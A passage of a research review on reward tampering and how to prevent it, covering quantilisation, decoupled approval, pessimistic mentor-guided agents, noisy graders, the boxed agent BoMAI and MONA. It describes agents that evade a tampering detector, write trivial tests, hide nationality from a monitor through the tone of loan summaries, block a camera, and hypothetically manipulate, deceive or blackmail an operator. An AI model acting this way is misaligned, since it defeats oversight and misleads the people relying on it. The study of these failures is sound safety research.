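A higher threshold gives a better reward if the state is honest, but it also leaves fewer honest states to choose from. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold | Regret is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
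| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The Bayesian agent's regret could be close to 1 under the same conditions. Randomness helps because a maximiser prefers the corrupt states. If those states were scattered at random, a maximiser would rarely end up in one.

The agent has to choose at random between states, not actions. Suppose one action leads to an honest state and 99 actions lead to a corrupt one. An agent that sometimes acts at random will nearly always reach the corrupt state, while a quantilising agent picks each state half the time. The result also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If the robot's map splits the shower into 99 squares but shows the kitchen as one, the robot will almost certainly choose the shower. *Embedded Agency* raises the general question of where a trustworthy set of options would come from.

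Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation in a small gridworld. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while each goal tile had a true reward of 0.9. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
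| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With four goal tiles, an equally likely choice among the five tiles above the threshold would average 0.72, close to the results. With one goal tile, an equally likely choice among the tiles above the threshold would average 0.45, so the agent with δ = 0.8 did much worse than the theory predicts, and Everitt and colleagues don't explain why. The averages also don't show a large risk. Once the agent has chosen the corrupt tile, it stays there, so an equally likely choice among five tiles would ruin about one run in five.

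Quantilisation may help prevent reward tampering if tampering takes a long, precise sequence of actions that few plans contain. But it also makes the agent pass over the best honest plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects such limits to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure, because they restrict all of the agent's planning and not just the harmful part.

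### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adapted decoupled feedback to neural networks. A supervisor gives approval scores to actions instead of rewarding outcomes. The supervisor considers an action's long-term consequences when scoring it, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval now.

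An ordinary approval-based agent requests feedback on the action it takes, so an action that tampers with the feedback also inflates its own score. A decoupled agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one, and requests feedback on the other.

Suppose the supervisor scores working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to that step's score. At first, the agent chooses each action half the time.

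| Action the agent asks about | Score if it also takes that action | Average score if it draws the two separately |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 |

The decoupled agent still tampers at first, but this raises both average scores by 5. Working keeps its lead of 1, so training gradually makes it more likely. For policy-gradient methods, the algebra is similar:

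average update = update from true approval + average corruption × average of ∇ log π

Here ∇ log π is the change to the network that makes the queried action more likely. Its average is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so the corruption cancels out.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the simulated 3D world used to test the method. The world stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then unlocks a door to reach a large apple worth 10. The supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, and its feedback included no penalty for tampering.

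| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

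Even the agent with secure rewards disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, although it gained nothing by doing so. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate. The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time.

Most of the drop in tampering from 78% came from replacing long-term reward with immediate approval, though this change also gave the agent a supervisor that already knew how to do the task. Decoupling reduced tampering further with both learning methods.

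The proof assumes that tampering inflates the scores of all actions equally. This fails if an action raises only its own score, for example by persuading the supervisor that persuasion is good. Suppose tampering adds 10 only when the agent asks about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, its average score for tampering is 10p, which exceeds the score of 1 for working once p is above 10%. An agent that rarely tampers would still learn to work, and Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee like this is possible. The supervisor also has to judge actions the agent did not take. The experiments needed about 100 million steps, far more than people could score by hand.

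### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

The methods described so far let an agent try the corrupt option while it learns, which is unacceptable if one attempt could be disastrous. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that avoids unprecedented actions. The agent selects models of the world, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

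Suppose the agent's usual route is worth 0.7. The agent assigns probability 0.9 to a model in which a new shortcut is worth 1, and 0.1 to a model in which the shortcut is worth 0. An ordinary agent takes the shortcut, which has an expected value of 0.9. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent has to consider both models, so it values the shortcut at 0 and keeps to its usual route.

Such an agent would explore very little, so it can let a mentor choose its action. At each step, it samples one plausible model of the world and one plausible model of the mentor, and estimates how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring goes to zero.

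The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For each such event, the agent also considers a world that behaves exactly like the real one until the event occurs and then gives a reward of 0 forever. As with the threat in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, no evidence can count against this world until the event happens. If β is close enough to 1, the agent takes this world into account and won't cause the event unless the mentor does so first.

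The designer doesn't have to define the bad event. If the mentor never tampers with the reward, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never will, provided its models are complex enough for it to recognise tampering. But the agent also can't distinguish a harmful new event from a useful one, so it avoids inventions that are as simple to describe as the disasters. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. For example, if a mentor picks heads or tails at random and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to pick heads more often.

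Computing this agent's policy is infeasible except for very simple sets of models, but later work has made asking for help more practical. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent must either keep asking its mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy is of a kind the agent could learn in a safe setting, the agent's regret and its rate of asking can both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to environments with infinitely many states and irreversible actions.

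When a situation looks unfamiliar, an agent without a mentor can only decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) shows that this can work. It fails if every situation is far from anything the agent knows, because the agent then has no safe way to start learning.

### Noisy graders for language models

Language models often learn from automatic checkers that mark answers right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a checker by two error rates, the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of right answers it rejects. If these are 20% and 10%, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. Common training methods compare each answer with others to the same question, so only the difference of 0.7 matters:

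J = 1 − (wrong answers accepted) − (right answers rejected)

With J = 0.7, the training signal is 70% as strong as with a perfect checker but still points in the right direction. If J were negative, training would favour wrong answers.

Simple checkers often reject right answers in mathematics because they may not recognise an answer in an unexpected format. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a second language model to recheck rejected answers. It uses the results to estimate how often the checker rejects right answers, then corrects the training updates. This form of cross-checking depends on the second model not making the same mistakes as the checker.

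The formula for J assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right programs and rejects most wrong ones, but always accepts programs that hard-code the expected test results. J may be high at first, but training will favour the hard-coded programs because they earn an average reward of 1, while right programs earn 0.9. Robustness to random errors is therefore little evidence of robustness to reward hacking.

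Pessimism is one response to such loopholes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to best-of-N sampling, where a system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. The estimate is reliable only for typical answers, so the method subtracts a penalty that is larger for less typical answers. A typical answer with a score of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.05 then beats a bizarre one with a score of 1 and a penalty of 0.5. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes something similar for training. Developers often keep a model close to one that imitates people, but an ordinary imitator gives some probability to strange actions that it can't rule out. A pessimistic imitator excludes anything the person might never do and asks for help when it is unsure, though people might then have to stay involved indefinitely.

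None of these methods deals with a model that influences which comparisons its graders see. *Alignment Tampering* trained a model so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. Graders preferred the better answers, and the reward model learned to favour the word as well. Between two otherwise similar answers, it scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time. Further training on these preferences raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

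Every grader in this experiment could be honest and accurate. In a separate survey, people's choices showed the same pattern, so a majority vote would not have exposed a faulty report. Existing remedies reduced the bias but also made the answers worse. The researchers deliberately created the link between quality and bias, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a link arises by itself. When they removed the link, training no longer amplified the bias.

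## Does a short horizon keep an agent from tampering?

To tamper with its reward signal, an agent must often give up reward while it gains control of the signal, and it gets more reward only later. An agent that doesn't look far enough ahead therefore has no reason to start. A short horizon is a fault in most tasks, but it might be useful as a safeguard against tampering.

Suppose tampering takes c steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and then pays 1 at every step. Honest work pays r at every step. Over a horizon of H steps, tampering yields H − c and honest work yields r × H, so tampering is worthwhile only if

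H − c > r × H, or H > c/(1 − r)

With c = 50 and r = 0.9, the threshold is 500 steps. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead expects a total reward of 50 from tampering and 90 from work, so it chooses work. With geometric discounting, the agent tampers if γ^c > r, which here means an effective horizon above about 475 steps.

If tampering takes only one step, however, the threshold falls to 10. The same agent then expects 99 from tampering and tampers at once. The threshold also falls when honest work pays badly:

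| Steps that tampering takes | Threshold if honest work pays 0.9 | Threshold if honest work pays 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 83 |
| 10 | 100 | 17 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.7 |

A short horizon therefore prevents slow schemes but not quick ones, and it gives the least protection on hard tasks. The agent may also get partway through a slow scheme by accident. If its ordinary work happens to complete 41 of the 50 steps, the threshold for the remaining nine is 90, so an agent with a horizon of 100 will finish them.

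The same inequality also keeps an agent from making legitimate investments. If a cleaning robot could raise its reward from 0.9 to 1 by spending 50 steps repairing its brushes, the numbers would be identical, so it would never make the repair. A designer who shortens an agent's horizon has to block the quick ways of tampering and also find another source of foresight.

### An agent in a sealed room

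In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter try to block quick ways of tampering by physically isolating the agent. Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets 0 for every remaining step. A time limit ends any episode that runs too long.

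BoMAI maximises only the total reward of the current episode. The argument for its safety is short:

1. The agent can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room.
2. By then the episode is over, and its rewards are already fixed.
3. So nothing the agent could bring about outside would increase the reward it is trying to maximise.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent earns 0.8 at each. At step 60, it could persuade the operator to leave the room and build a machine that takes over the reward channel. That would end the episode, so the agent would lose the 32 units of reward it could have earned in the remaining 40 steps. The machine could affect only later episodes, to which the agent gives no weight. The room therefore makes c longer than the agent's horizon for any plan that relies on events outside it.

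BoMAI learns about its environment much as AIXI does, but it plans using only the most probable model. It sometimes lets a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode, more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability of consulting the mentor goes to zero. They expect it to do far better than any human, because people learn only a fraction of what their observations could teach them. The proof requires the true environment to be among the models the agent considers. This means the agent has to simulate whole worlds, so nobody can run it.

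### What the agent has to believe

The safety argument describes the real room, but the agent acts on its own model of the room. Its past rewards fit equally well whether the reward is the number the operator types or the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. An agent that believed the reward was the stored number might trick the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that eventually changed the cell. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's example of a camera pointed at a screen has the same ambiguity. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter conclude that a causal diagram with no path to tampering doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the agent may believe in a different diagram.

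Their remedy is a prior that penalizes memory use during an episode. Each model may use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model in which only the room affects the current reward can wait until the episode ends to simulate the outside world. A model in which outside events also affect that reward has to simulate them during the episode, which should take more memory. With β = 1/2, each extra cell halves a model's weight, so 20 extra cells divide it by about a million.

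They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1. The proof relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which says that every sufficiently accurate model of the harmful kind needs more memory than the true model. As evidence, they report that among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use grew with the size of the environment. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it doesn't rule out an unusually compact model of the harmful kind. A small β may also slow the agent's learning, because it penalises any accurate model that needs more memory than a crude one.

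The result also assumes that no information leaves the room while the door is closed and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

### Objections to the boxed agent

Cohen asked for criticism of an early version of the work in a 2019 forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and paid prizes for the best comments. The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that the operator is in the room with the agent. If the agent can manipulate the operator's mind, it can get the maximum reward within the episode, and a short horizon doesn't prevent tampering that quick. Cohen agreed, and the revised paper claims only that the agent is "unambitious", not that it is benign.

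Dai also worried that a manipulated operator might carry a harmful and contagious idea out of the room, even though the agent had no incentive to spread it. Cohen thought a catastrophe was unlikely when nothing was trying to cause one. He added that designers could change the setup after a failure, for example by adding a second person who watches the operator and can set the episode's rewards to 0. But this works only if somebody notices the failure, and skilful manipulation would be hard to notice.

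Another commenter thought that making the operator harder to manipulate would give the agent more reason to look for another way out, such as using the computer's circuits to affect matter outside the room. Cohen accepted that the setup isn't safe if the room leaks.

Paul Christiano objected that the agent would give answers that look good to a human rather than answers that are good. In an example from Dai's comment, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. Even if he does, the agent will tell him that he doesn't, because a truthful answer would send him out of the room and end the agent's rewards. Cohen conceded that the agent can do only tasks that an operator can score without leaving the room.

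He suggested getting around this limit through repeated episodes. A cancer researcher could ask for a research proposal, test it outside, and return better able to judge the next one. In a later episode, the operator could ask for the best argument against the proposal. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter think designers can safely experiment this way because a deceptive answer, unlike a bid for power, isn't an existential danger. Progress might be slow, though, because the agent would also choose its counterarguments to be persuasive.

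*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* also considers blackmail. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the damage, since it doesn't care what happens there. The paper's reply is that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. This seems right for an open threat, but it wouldn't protect an operator who didn't realise he was carrying out the agent's plan.

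The theorem's most serious limitation is that it only describes what happens eventually. A commenter argued that this kind of safety is easy to get if one assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong first. Each time a false model leads the agent to tamper, the model's prediction fails and the model loses weight, so the agent stops after finitely many attempts, but a single attempt might be enough for a disaster. Cohen answered that his prior is meant to reject harmful models without testing them. The paper also argues, plausibly but outside the proof, that the agent should learn that opening the door ends its reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there.

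### Letting an overseer look ahead

BoMAI leaves foresight beyond the episode to the people who use its answers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, bring human foresight into the training of neural networks. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". MONA still reinforces an action for its immediate reward, but it replaces the rewards that follow with a judgment:

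value of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future, made without seeing what the action leads to. The cleaning robot could now learn to repair its brushes, because an overseer can see that the repair would be useful. It wouldn't learn to begin a 50-step tampering scheme that earns nothing at first, unless the overseer mistook the opening steps for useful work. It is enough that those steps don't look helpful, even if the overseer doesn't recognise them as tampering.

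The agent can still gain by manipulating the approval for its current step. Decoupled approval is meant to remove that incentive too, by scoring a different action from the one the agent takes. MONA targets schemes that need at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues call these multi-step reward hacking, a term they use to include tampering.

Experiments in three settings compared MONA agents with agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Both kinds of agent received the same rewards in each setting. The only difference was how far back a later reward could influence an earlier action.

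A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the program's reward was the share of the first model's tests that it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. When the problem was to remove repeated items from a list, it tested only the empty list, then submitted a program that always returned an empty list. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on hidden, high-quality tests. Both results held on average over ten training runs. The researchers had prompted the model to program badly so that training had something to improve, and they suspect this affected what it learned.

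**Judging loan applications.** The model had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the right decision matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model could score higher by hiding the nationality in the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same income and expenses favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Both the ordinary model and the MONA model kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

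In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The reward is 1 for each box pushed in and −0.01 for every other step. If pushing in one box took 5 steps and blocking the camera to push in both took 15, the total rewards would be 0.96 and 1.87. Agents that planned one step at a time with good approval pushed in a single box, while those with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

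The approval in the grid world came from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with two classifiers, which estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two. Heath compared the results with data that the original team had released for agents trained with PPO:

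| Agent | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (original data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval (original data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval (Heath's run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the released data contain, but the training was not repeated independently. The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that seldom manages to push in one box has little chance of pushing in two. The agent had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath attributes its poor performance to too little training.

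### The price of short sight

The overseer's foresight limits what a MONA agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would go on to collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better by finding a better next action than the expert would have chosen. But it won't learn a plan whose early steps look useless to the overseer. Their example is a move by the program AlphaGo, the 37th of its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer scoring it in advance would have discouraged it.

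Showing the overseer the consequences of each action gives it more foresight, but better forecasts of reward can make the agent less safe. The researchers tried showing consequences on the loan task by having a frozen copy of a model make the decision from each summary and using the result as approval. The hacking returned, and the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model towards the right nationality. A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it was good. The overseer therefore needs to judge whether a plan makes sense as well as whether it will score well.

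A designer can also compromise by letting the agent look a few steps ahead. In the grid world, this helped when approval was noisy, and some intermediate horizons gave good performance without any hacking. But a longer horizon is not guaranteed to bring more reward, and a shorter one is not guaranteed to be safer. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts one step or all three takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that counts two steps prefers the second, by 9 to −9, and ends with −91. Similarly, a short-sighted agent could take the first steps of a hack because those steps happened to bring reward.

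The designer must also decide how much the agent can do in one step. In the programming task, MONA does nothing to stop a model from cheating within a single turn by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge reliably, and for a very capable agent that might be very small. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they judged that the loss of performance outweighed the danger.

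### Does training on short episodes make an agent short-sighted?

BoMAI is short-sighted by definition because its formula adds up only the current episode's rewards, but a trained network has no such formula inside it. Turner argues that training on reward needn't produce an agent that pursues reward. By the same reasoning, training on short episodes needn't produce an agent that cares only about the current episode. Farquhar and colleagues draw a comparison with language models, which learn to predict one token at a time yet write coherent paragraphs. They claim only that MONA removes the incentive training would otherwise give for multi-step hacking. A model might still hack over many steps because of a character its developers gave it, or because it learned to plan on its own.

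Training on short episodes discourages a model from giving up reward now to gain something in a later episode. But it doesn't weaken a long-term goal that the model can pursue without losing reward within the episode. For example, o3 may follow its grader only to protect some other goal, a possibility that Højmark and colleagues couldn't rule out. If so, it would lose no reward by doing this, and training would not select against that goal. Language models are also first trained on text by people who plan years ahead, so short episodes would have to remove an existing habit of long-range planning, not just avoid creating one.

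The MONA experiments don't settle the matter. The tasks for language models had only two steps, and the main grid-world results came from an algorithm with the horizon built into it. A more direct test would be to give a MONA-trained model a new, longer task and check whether it gives up early reward to get more later.

The answer also matters for the sealed room. If a trained network replaced BoMAI and gave even slight weight to later episodes, an operator who left the room with its advice could help it earn reward in those episodes.
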